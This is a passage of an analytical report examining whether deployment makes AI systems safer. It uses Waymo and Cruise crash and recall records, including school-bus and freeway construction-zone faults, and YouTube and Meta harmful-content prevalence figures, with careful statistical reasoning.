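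Waymo recorded no serious-injury crashes in 92 million miles in 2026, but this is weak evidence that its cars had become safer. At the earlier rate, that distance would have produced about 1.6 such crashes, with a 20% chance of none. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.033 per million miles, almost double the earlier one. A recent crash could also be missing from the count, because Waymo takes this outcome from police reports and marks a case as unknown until it obtains the report. The result does show that the newest miles were much safer than human driving, since human drivers would have had about 18 such crashes over the same distance.

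Waymo's injury crash rate fell by 18%, but it would have fallen by about 22% if the mix of cities had stayed the same. Los Angeles, which has had Waymo's highest injury rate, grew from 22% to 32% of the miles. Adding Atlanta makes little difference. With it included, the newest miles had 61 injury crashes in 100.6 million miles, or 0.61 per million, though this includes some Atlanta miles from 2025.

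Within cities, however, the cars seem to have moved to easier streets. The hub's human benchmark, which reflects where Waymo drives, fell 16%, from 3.90 injury crashes per million miles for the period up to December to about 3.28 for the newest miles. Nearly all of that fall comes from the San Francisco area, probably because the fleet spread beyond the dense city centre. Over the newest miles, human drivers would have had about 302 injury crashes and Waymo had 54, which is 82.1% fewer, compared with 81.7% fewer up to December. For airbag crashes, Waymo had 78% fewer than human drivers would have had, compared with 83% fewer up to December.

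On this evidence, Waymo's safety relative to human drivers did not measurably improve in the first half of 2026. Waymo sometimes revises its benchmark, so some of the 16% may reflect a revision rather than easier streets. Even so, the apparent 18% improvement is not strong enough evidence that the fleet is getting safer per mile.

A real improvement could easily go undetected in data of this size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in the injury rate, Waymo would need roughly 500 million miles in each of the two periods. Detecting even a halving of the serious-injury rate would take more than four billion miles per period. At Waymo's current pace of over four million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), each period would last about 20 years.

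The IIHS study contains better evidence of an early improvement. Waymo's rate of injury crashes fell from 0.66 per million miles in 2023 to 0.20 in 2024, while the human rate barely changed. There were only 14 such crashes, six in 2023 and eight in 2024. If the true rate had stayed the same, the probability of six or more of them falling in 2023 would have been only about 3%. The rate of all police-reportable crashes also fell, from 1.75 to 1.18, though chance could explain that.

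Bishop and Bloomfield's reasoning would predict a large early gain followed by slow progress, because engineers find the frequent faults first. But 14 crashes are weak evidence for that pattern. Teoh and colleagues conclude only that Waymo "is maintaining a level of safety" as its technology develops and it expands.

Their study also shows why it is risky to infer a trend from the gap between the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers. Between 2023 and 2024, the human crash rate rose by 22% in Phoenix and fell by 25% in San Francisco. The number of crashes hardly changed in either city, but the official mileage estimates changed abruptly. The researchers suspect a data error or a change in state reporting.

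A study of the whole industry found no clear trend either. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, divided incidents by the autonomous miles that companies reported to California from December 2020 to November 2024. The rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. With no underlying trend, a slope at least that steep in either direction would appear about 27% of the time (p = 0.274). The incidents came from a public database built on media reports, and the database correlated very weakly with California's mandatory collision reports (a correlation of 0.123). So this result is weak evidence for or against an improvement.

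The study later assumes that safety rarely gets worse within an unchanging deployment, because no profit-seeking company wants to make its cars more dangerous. That is a reasonable guess about motives, but it isn't evidence that learning makes the cars safer.

### What kinds of crashes remain

Waymo could learn to avoid most of the crashes it causes without its overall crash rate falling much, because other drivers cause most of the crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was the main contributor, or might have been, in only 10 of its 64 police-reportable crashes. Preventing all 10 would have lowered the crash rate by just 16%.

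In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Rear-end crashes now make up 88 of the hub's 183 injury crashes. Another 23 are secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier collision.

Excluding these two types, injury crashes across all five areas fell from 0.32 to 0.18 per million miles, with an interval of 4% to 67% for the reduction. That would be a meaningful gain, but it depends on choosing a subset after seeing the data, and it doesn't account for the easier streets. Airbag crashes of the same remaining types, a more severe outcome, went from 0.09 to 0.11 per million miles, so they don't confirm the improvement.

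Jang used a language model to classify crashes by type from the written accounts of every company that files federal reports. He then calculated the share of crashes each type made up, which does not require mileage data. Two types made up a consistently smaller share of crashes among driverless cars than among human drivers. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the share was 23% to 46% of the human share, and for single-vehicle crashes it was 19% to 56%. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the automated car was behind about 12 times for every 100 times it was in front, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal.

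A change in shares cannot show whether crashes became more or less frequent. Jang's results suggest that driverless cars are good at avoiding the errors people make, such as misjudging a gap or running off the road, but give little evidence about whether the cars avoid more of those errors now than in 2021.

Jang also found three flaws in the federal data that could mislead anyone looking for a trend:

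- Waymo enters "None" as the operator of a driverless car, whereas Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, entered a remote operator. A search for "None" finds 456 crashes in 2021–2024, of which 455 are Waymo's.
- Companies often tow a driverless car because it cannot resume driving by itself, even when the damage is light. In 791 crashes only the automated car needed a tow, against 159 in which the other vehicle did. Towing is therefore a poor sign of severity.
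- About 52% of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside. This accounts for about 42% of the gap between human and driverless crashes in how often somebody was hurt.

The share of miles driven with passengers affects the trend in the injury rate as well as its level. If that share were larger in 2026 than in earlier years, the injury rate would rise even if Waymo's software drove no worse.

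The reporting rules also changed in June 2025. Companies no longer had to report many minor crashes, which Waymo expected to reduce the number of reports. A chart of all reported crashes per mile would therefore show an improvement in mid-2025 even if the cars drove no better. Injury and airbag crashes still have to be reported in full, so they can be compared more reliably across that date.

It is also hard to judge who caused a crash, because the companies write the accounts. In 26 crashes, data on the point of contact showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle, but Jang's language model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. The IIHS researchers may have read more accurately, but they relied on similar text to judge who contributed most to a crash.

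### What the record shows about deaths

The hub includes fatal crashes in the category of serious injury or worse and doesn't report them separately. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles in its operating areas for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes alone.

In the IIHS data, human drivers in the study areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have been in roughly one fatal crash during the 50 million miles that IIHS studied, where none occurred, and roughly six in the 271.3 million miles on the hub.

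Only three crashes fall into the hub's most serious category, so at most three were fatal, unless some cases still await a police report. If none was fatal, a fleet with the human rate of fatal crashes would match that record only about 0.2% of the time. If all three were, such a fleet would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. Waymo's cars are therefore probably in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would be, but the size of the difference is uncertain. There are too few fatal crashes to show a trend.

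Small samples are even less informative when Waymo enters a new city. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that a typical driver in Atlanta would have had about 1.2 serious-injury or fatal crashes over the same miles, while Waymo had none. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had no such crashes about 30% of the time.

Waymo has tried to fill the gap with simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence about familiar human errors, but not about deaths that would result from mistakes only a computer would make.

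### How much of the gain came from deployment data

The timing suggests that most of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers did not come from its large driverless fleet. Waymo opened its public service in Phoenix in 2020, when its cars drove only 74,000 miles there without a human driver. By 7.1 million miles, they already had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and that figure changed little over the next 264 million miles.

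Much of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers probably came from its design. Its software cannot be drunk or distracted by a phone, it is programmed to keep to the speed limit, and the cars' sensors cover every direction at once. The company also tests its software in simulation and restricts where the cars drive. In the IIHS study, almost half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% for human drivers, which reflects how different its roads were. Waymo also credits its remote assistants with part of its ability to expand safely.

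Some of the early learning also came from real roads. Google and Waymo tested their cars for years with a trained person ready to take over, and records of that driving are deployment data too. A 2017 study by Teoh and Kidd found that Google's test cars crashed 64% less often than human drivers. The public record isn't enough to tell how much of that safety came from lessons learned on those drives and how much came from better sensors or simulation. But it does suggest that a company can learn a great deal on real roads while a human driver still protects the public.

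Defenders of deploy-to-learn could plausibly argue that Waymo's fleet improved even though its crash rate stayed flat. Waymo kept adding cities and neighbourhoods, and a fleet that learned nothing might have got worse as it expanded. This fits the IIHS remark about maintaining safety. But the newest miles were on streets where human drivers crash less often, so the argument is weaker for 2026 if streets that are easier for people are also easier for software.

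Comparing software versions within the same city would help, since a repair should make the new version safer than the old one. The hub pools all releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) divided 648 Waymo crashes of any severity, from June 2025 to April 2026, among three combinations of vehicle generation and software version, four cities and five quarterly periods. Even the largest group, one version in Phoenix in one quarter, had only a few dozen crashes.

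Jang also had to estimate mileage, because Waymo does not publish it by software version. He divided the miles among cities according to each city's share of all past miles, which gives too few to a city where Waymo is growing fast. He assigned Austin 7.3 million miles for the whole period, but two editions of the hub, the later one from Waymo, imply that Waymo's cars drove 5.1 million miles there in the first quarter of 2026 alone. The high crash rate he reports for Austin is therefore probably too high, and his data can't show whether newer software was safer.

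Mileage does not seem to be the main factor in readiness for driverless service. Tesla's customers have driven far more miles with its automated system than Waymo's fleet has driven, but Tesla was not ready for driverless service first. When it opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in each car, although its customers had already driven billions of miles while supervising the system. One possible reason is that Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses radar and laser sensors.

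Tesla's supervised miles are also hard to use as a safety record. When a person takes over in time, the software's failure never becomes a crash, so the crash rate measures the car and the person together. Engineers can still learn from these interventions, since each may show where the software was about to fail. But supervision adds risks. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that monitoring partial automation is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. The institute also notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate how often other companies' driverless cars crash.

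Waymo describes a more modest role for its crash record than deploy-to-learn would suggest. Each new release must pass the company's safety checks before it reaches the public, and Waymo says the hub's data help validate those checks afterwards. This could be a real benefit of deployment, because if the checks keep predicting good results on the road, the company has more reason to trust them for the next release or city. Finding and repairing faults is a different benefit, and it is easier to trace in individual cases, such as Waymo's recalls, than in the crash rate of a whole fleet.

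## When a robotaxi fleet finds a dangerous fault, does the repair hold?

Waymo's recall repairs have had mixed results. Its cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software repair in November 2025, though they may have largely stopped doing so since March 2026. About three months after a repair for freeway construction zones, its cars were driving into closed lanes again. Hardly any of these incidents caused a crash, so they barely affect Waymo's published crash rates.

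### How the school-bus fault arose

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the side, because children may be crossing. In its recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, Waymo explained why its cars failed to do so (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in its way, and the car drove past the bus.

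The fault therefore came from an update. Fixing the fault could at best make the cars as safe around school buses as they were in early August, so even a perfect repair would not have shown long-run improvement.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case of the problem on 22 September. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo drove around the front of a stopped school bus and past children getting off. A media report of that incident led NHTSA to open an investigation, which it described in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before. Waymo's engineers traced the cause in October, while studying a rise in such events.

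The best independent evidence came from Austin, Texas, where the school district's bus cameras filmed 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Few places can check a driverless fleet this well. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents, but that could mean either that the cars committed no violations there or that nobody filmed them.

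### The repair and the recall

Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a fix without waiting for its next regular release. It installed the new software gradually between 5 and 17 November. In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the Austin district complained that five violations had happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road.

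All five happened by 14 November, before Waymo had installed the new software on all its cars. They show that Waymo reassured the district too early, but not that the repair failed.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school-run hours. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced the recall but declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 cars and required no further work because they all already had the fix.

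The violations continued. Austin had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. If the five extra violations all came after 17 November, the rate was about one per school week, allowing for holidays, compared with the district's figure of 1.5 per week before the repair. Chance could easily explain a difference that small.

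At least some of the later violations seem to have had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a bus coming the other way. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past it. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

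The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but this does not look like the fault that Waymo had repaired. The software stopped the car and requested help from a remote assistant, who gave the wrong answer. Remote assistants can therefore cause failures as well as prevent them.

The recalled fault probably explained only some of the violations before the repair. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had 19 violations by then, so at least seven either had another cause or never led to a citation. The November release included other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, which suggests Waymo knew the problem was wider.

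The district's transport director offered Waymo's engineers tests with buses in a car park, and Waymo updated its software again a couple of weeks later, according to School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*. More violations followed that update too. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB added an incident on 25 March to its investigation.

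### Did the repair fail?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 cars to investigate whether a recall had fixed the defect. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the repair complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That timing does not settle whether the repair failed.

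The period after the repair was much longer than the period before it. Austin's school year had run for about 13 weeks when Waymo finished the rollout, and about 35 more school weeks passed before NHTSA opened its query. If incidents had continued at the same weekly rate, about 73% of them would have come after the repair. The fleet's weekly mileage also grew from about two million to more than four million, and more people were watching for violations after the publicity of autumn 2025.

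An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose each driverless car in a city meets five stopped school buses per school week.

| Hypothetical city | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| School weeks | 10 | 30 |
| Driverless cars | 200 | 400 |
| Encounters with stopped school buses | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Illegal passes | 20 | 30 |
| Illegal passes per 10,000 encounters | 20 | 5 |

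Here the failure rate fell by three quarters after the repair, even though 60% of the illegal passes came after it. If the repair had done nothing, there would have been 120 passes afterwards, or 86% of the total, so most of the passes would have come after the repair either way.

The rate alone cannot show whether the repair removed the original fault. Suppose that fault caused 15 of the 20 early passes, and other faults caused the remaining five. If other faults caused all 30 later passes, the repair worked perfectly, and the other faults kept causing five passes per 10,000 encounters, as before. If the original fault caused ten of the 30, the repair was incomplete, even though the overall rate fell just as far. NHTSA therefore needs the cause of each incident as well as the number of encounters. Waymo's logs should contain much of this information.

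Other published comparisons also don't account for how often vehicles meet stopped school buses. School Transportation News calculated that one in four Waymos had illegally passed a bus in Austin, compared with one in 263 ordinary vehicles. But a robotaxi works all day and may meet many more school buses than a private car. Citations are a slightly better guide. The district had mailed more than 6,700 to drivers of all kinds since August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo's 19 violations are about 0.3% of that total. Its cars did better than human drivers if they made up more than 0.3% of the traffic that met stopped buses, and worse if they made up less, but nobody has published that share.

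Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply to the query, which said that the company had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". If this is right, it is good evidence that the cars improved. Austin's schools were open for about 20 weeks between the end of March and early November, so at the 2025 rate of 1.5 violations a week, the district would have recorded about 30.

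But the reply is limited because a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and many incidents have neither. The first case that Waymo's monitoring found, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation. A quiet period from April also doesn't show that the November repair worked, because Waymo had made at least one more update by then and may also have changed how its remote assistants handle buses.

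The reply is also hard to reconcile with NHTSA's statement. If nearly all the incidents had stopped by the end of March, those after the repair must have happened within about 15 school weeks, hardly longer than the period before it. For most of the incidents to fall in those weeks, the weekly number cannot have dropped much after November. Austin's published count doesn't fit that pattern, with 19 violations before the repair and only about five in the two months after it. NHTSA has probably counted many incidents from elsewhere, perhaps from Waymo's own records. Bot Mutiny reports that NHTSA is keeping both the manufacturer's figure and the total confidential, so outsiders cannot check this.

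Most likely, the November repair removed one cause of the violations but left others, which later changes reduced. If so, learning from deployment worked, but it took several attempts over about six months, and children were exposed to the remaining faults in the meantime.

### Construction zones and closed lanes

Waymo's record on freeways is worse. According to its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones in April 2026, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations tracked planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo found that the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding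 other hazards.

This time Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find and fix the causes, and in June it recalled 3,871 cars. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them proper priority, and slow the car if it might be inside one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. Because freeway service was restricted, the company had little chance to check the repair in ordinary driverless use before relying on it.

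*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, followed by three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide.

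*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes two more recalls, which Waymo filed on 19 November. One concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and was still working on a repair. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had obeyed the officer until something temporarily blocked its view of them. Waymo finished repairing that fault on 6 November.

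Whether the closed-lane recall concerns a new fault depends on how finely one sorts the failures. Missing a sign on a ramp, driving between cones and staying in a closed lane may well be different engineering faults, but to a road worker each means a car arriving at speed where no car should be. The DMV treated them as the same failure, which is the better view for judging safety. Waymo's measures after April did not prevent the May incidents, and its June software did not prevent those in the autumn. Each repair seems to have been too narrow to cover the next variation.

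The June repair could have lowered the rate of incidents in construction zones, even though more occurred in autumn. Waymo does not publish how many construction zones its cars pass safely, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate. But the repair was not good enough for the cars to stay on freeways.

The traffic-control fault looks new, but as in the school-bus fault, the car first responded correctly and then moved when it should have waited. If Waymo's engineers treated setting off too early as one problem, a single repair might cover several such situations. The filings don't show whether they have tried this.

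The freeway incidents also came in clusters of five, seven and three in a day. Every car runs much the same software, so a closure that confuses one car is likely to confuse the next, until somebody steps in. The clusters make the problem easier to notice, but one fault can put several cars among road workers before anyone can react.

Keeping cars off freeways prevents these failures completely, but it changes the cars' operating domain rather than repairing the fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo also began with an interim remedy when its cars slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. Such restrictions are sensible, but they may leave the fault in the software.

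### How many cars were affected?

Press reports give several figures for the number of Waymo cars involved, mostly because each filing covers a different group of cars.

| Date and subject | Cars | Cars covered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, school-bus investigation | 2,000 (estimate) | Fifth-generation system |
| December 2025, school-bus recall | 3,067 | Fifth-generation driverless cars with the faulty software |
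| June 2026, construction-zone recall | 3,871 | Fifth-generation cars able to use freeways without a driver |
| November 2026, school-bus query | 2,895 | Fifth-generation system |
| November 2026, closed-lane and traffic-control recalls | 4,488 | Fifth- and sixth-generation systems |

The figure of 2,895 is harder to explain. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes these as fifth-generation cars, but Waymo counted 3,871 such cars in June. NHTSA may be counting only the cars in the December recall that are still in service, which would mean Waymo has retired 172 of them.

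St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that the query covers nearly three quarters of Waymo's fleet. That is true for the June fleet figure, but the 2,895 cars the query covers are only about 65% of the 4,488 that Rivers reports for November.

### The Cruise crash

Waymo's school-bus and freeway faults were common enough for engineers to see repeatedly. The fault that ended the driverless service of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was a tail failure. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to seven miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

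Cruise said in its recall filing that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to move out of traffic after a side impact, which is often sensible but was disastrous with a person under the car.

Cruise's early public account described how the car had braked and stopped but left out the dragging, as did its first written reports to NHTSA. Cruise staff also played video of the crash in meetings with regulators. The California DMV said it had seen footage only up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. Lawyers Cruise hired to review the episode found that staff had relied on the video to reveal the dragging and had not pointed it out. They also found that a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing the video properly.

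The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere. In November it recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a crash like this one. Cruise made the repair within weeks but needed much longer to regain trust, and it had not resumed driverless service when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

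Cruise estimated that, without the repair, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered only about five million miles by then. By the rule of three, the repaired cars would have to drive about 30 million miles without a recurrence to show a rate below one in 10 million miles, and about 300 million to show a rate below one in 100 million. Cruise could replay the recorded crash to check that the new software kept the car still. But no fleet of its size could have driven enough miles to show that the repair also worked in variants of that crash.

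### What recall cases leave out

Recalls and investigations are a biased sample of repairs. A fault reaches the public record when it is dangerous, somebody notices it and, often, it comes back. If Waymo's engineers see a car hesitate at an odd junction and fix the problem in the next release, nobody outside the company will hear of it. There may be hundreds of such repairs, most of them successful, so recalls and investigations cannot show what proportion of repairs hold.

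These cases are better evidence about where the process breaks down. Detection worked fairly well once a failure had happened several times, especially where outsiders had cameras. Repairs came within weeks, but tended to fix one cause of a dangerous behaviour and leave others. Checking whether repairs had worked was the weakest step. Waymo told a school district that updates were in place while violations continued, and it returned to freeways with software that proved inadequate by the autumn. In both cases, people found out on public roads that the problem remained.

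## Have recommender systems shown less harmful content over time?

A smaller share of YouTube views go to rule-breaking videos than in 2017. On Facebook and Instagram, views of violent content have become more common since Meta, which owns both, loosened its enforcement in 2025. There is little public evidence that the most serious harms have become rarer on any of these platforms. Those harms affect few people or come from few events, so they barely change a platform-wide average.

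In one respect, recommender systems are easier to measure than driverless cars. Waymo has had too few serious crashes to show a trend, but a large platform has billions of views a day, so it can estimate a failure rate of one in a thousand quite precisely every quarter.

### How platforms measure exposure

YouTube's main measure is the violative view rate, the percentage of views that go to videos breaking its rules. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and calculates the rate from their decisions, leaving out spam. Meta publishes a similar estimate called prevalence. Both measures count views, so a violating video with a million views counts a million times as much as one with a single view.

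Suppose reviewers label 500,000 randomly chosen views and find 850 violations. The estimated rate is 0.17%, with a 95% interval of about 0.16% to 0.18%. That is precise enough to detect a modest change from one quarter to the next.

Platforms also publish figures about removals, which are much less useful. YouTube (2021) reported that automated systems detected 94% of violating content, and that it removed 75% before ten views. These percentages cover only the content that YouTube found, so they would be the same if it had missed half of all violations. Such percentages can also change for unclear reasons. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* shows that the share of removed videos taken down before anyone had watched them fell from 75% in late 2017 to 65% in late 2019. The drop could reflect slower detection or a different mix of videos.

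An outside auditor examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that Meta had prepared them fairly by its own criteria, according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022). This is some reassurance that the figures were calculated correctly, but this kind of audit does not test whether the criteria capture what hurts people.

### YouTube's fall and Meta's rise

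YouTube has measured its violative view rate since 2017 and first published it in April 2021. The published rate was 0.16–0.18%, more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017, when it must have been above 0.5%. This is good evidence that YouTube became safer per view, at least by its own rules.

Some of that improvement probably came from deployment data. YouTube says on disinfocode.eu, where platforms describe their work against disinformation in Europe, that machine learning helps it find content similar to what it has already removed, even before anyone views it. Each removal can then help it catch later violations, as deploy-to-learn predicts. But YouTube credits the fall to spending on people as well as technology, and it has not separated their effects. Searching for content similar to past violations is also likely to work best on common failures.

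The violative view rate can change when YouTube changes its rules, even if people watch the same videos. YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, and Google says this slightly raised the rate.

Meta's recent figures have moved in the other direction. When Meta added bullying to its published estimates, *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (Davis and Bhattacharyya, 2021) described prevalence over time as a benchmark for the company's progress in reducing it. In January 2025, Meta decided to focus its automated enforcement on the most serious violations and rely more on user reports for the rest. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* gives the first figures after that decision, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the newest.

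| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Share of Instagram views |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | 0.09% | |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | 0.09–0.10% |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | 0.14–0.15% |

The reported Facebook rate tripled in 18 months, partly because of changes in measurement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed that quarter's increases largely to changes in how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta also planned to start using AI tools to measure prevalence in 2026, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), so the newest figures may not be strictly comparable with earlier ones. Meta attributes the 2026 rise to real-world events.

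The figures from the first half of 2025 are better evidence about the looser enforcement, because they predate the new labelling. Meta attributed the first increase in people's exposure to violent content partly to people sharing more violating content and partly to its own efforts to make fewer enforcement mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed a further rise on Facebook that quarter to changes the company had made.

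Meta argues in its defence that wrongly removing harmless posts also does harm. It reported cutting enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, and in the first half of 2026 about 91% of its enforcement actions on Facebook were correct. Social Media Today objects that a platform that enforces less will make fewer mistakes, and points to a steep drop in action against bullying. Both arguments have some merit. A company has to choose between missing more violations and removing more innocent posts, and Meta moved towards missing more violations.

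In 2025, Meta could still detect violent content using what it had learned from years of usage data, but it chose to act on fewer of those posts. A platform can undo a safety gain from deployment by changing a threshold, whereas a repaired car usually stays repaired unless a later update brings back the old behaviour.

Meta reported one clear improvement. Nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of Facebook views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, after Meta used large language models to close enforcement gaps. Usage data may have revealed those gaps, but the better models could explain most of the drop.

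### What an average can hide

Prevalence depends on a platform's rules. When Meta relaxed its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, views of the newly permitted posts no longer counted, even if the posts upset people as much as before. The measure also counts a view of mild nudity the same as a view of far worse content in the same category.

An average also doesn't show who sees the harmful material. Suppose each user sees 500 posts a week and 0.1% of all views are harmful, an average of half a harmful view per user per week. If these views are spread randomly, about 39% of users see at least one that week. If they all go to the 1% of users who are recommended such material because of their past viewing, each of those users sees 50 and everyone else sees none. The published rate is 0.1% in both cases, but the second is much more dangerous if the material encourages self-harm.

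Harm can also concentrate on a few targets, and threats against a few hundred people could easily quadruple without visibly changing the prevalence figure for billions of users. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes an outside count of comments aimed at US politicians. After Meta reduced moderation, violent threats against lawmakers, including explicit calls to murder them, rose from 1,800 to 7,600, and hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000. These are counts rather than rates, and some of the growth could reflect angrier politics or more comments overall.

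Sampling also often misses rare harms. If a kind of content accounts for one in ten million views, a sample of 500,000 views has about a 5% chance of including it. On a platform with five billion views a day, people would see that content 500 times a day. By the rule of three, finding none of it in the sample would be compatible with as many as 30,000 views of it a day.

Mass violence is the extreme case because nearly all the exposure happens within days. After the massacre in Israel on 7 October 2023, many videos of the atrocities spread across social media. Victims later sued Meta, alleging that it knowingly enabled the distribution of live and recorded footage and failed to remove it. In October 2025, 12 state attorneys general asked the company to explain what it had done, in a letter published by the South Carolina Attorney General (2025). The allegations remain unproven. In the week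 after the attack, Meta said it had removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 posts in Hebrew and Arabic within three days. That figure is evidence of effort, but it doesn't measure how many people saw the posts Meta missed.

Meta had failed in this way before, in March 2019, when a gunman livestreamed his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. If the victims' account of 2023 is right, what Meta had learned in the four and a half years since was not enough to prevent a repeat, though many uploaders at once are harder to stop than one. Prevalence would be a poor way to settle the matter. If a platform has a trillion views in a quarter and 50 million of them are of atrocity footage, that footage raises prevalence by 0.005 percentage points, less than the width of the ranges Meta publishes.

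### YouTube's borderline recommendations

Some harmful videos break no rules, so the violative view rate doesn't count them. YouTube calls them borderline content. In January 2019, it announced that it would recommend fewer of them, such as videos that promote phony miracle cures, claim the earth is flat or make blatantly false claims about the 9/11 attacks. In June, it said that watch time from such recommendations had fallen by more than half, and by December it reported a 70% fall.

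Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, checked this from outside YouTube. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and collected the first 20 videos YouTube recommended after it. They then ran each day's 1,000 most recommended videos through a classifier that used the title, transcript, comments and other text to estimate whether a video promoted a conspiracy theory. When they checked the classifier by hand, 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of the conspiratorial videos.

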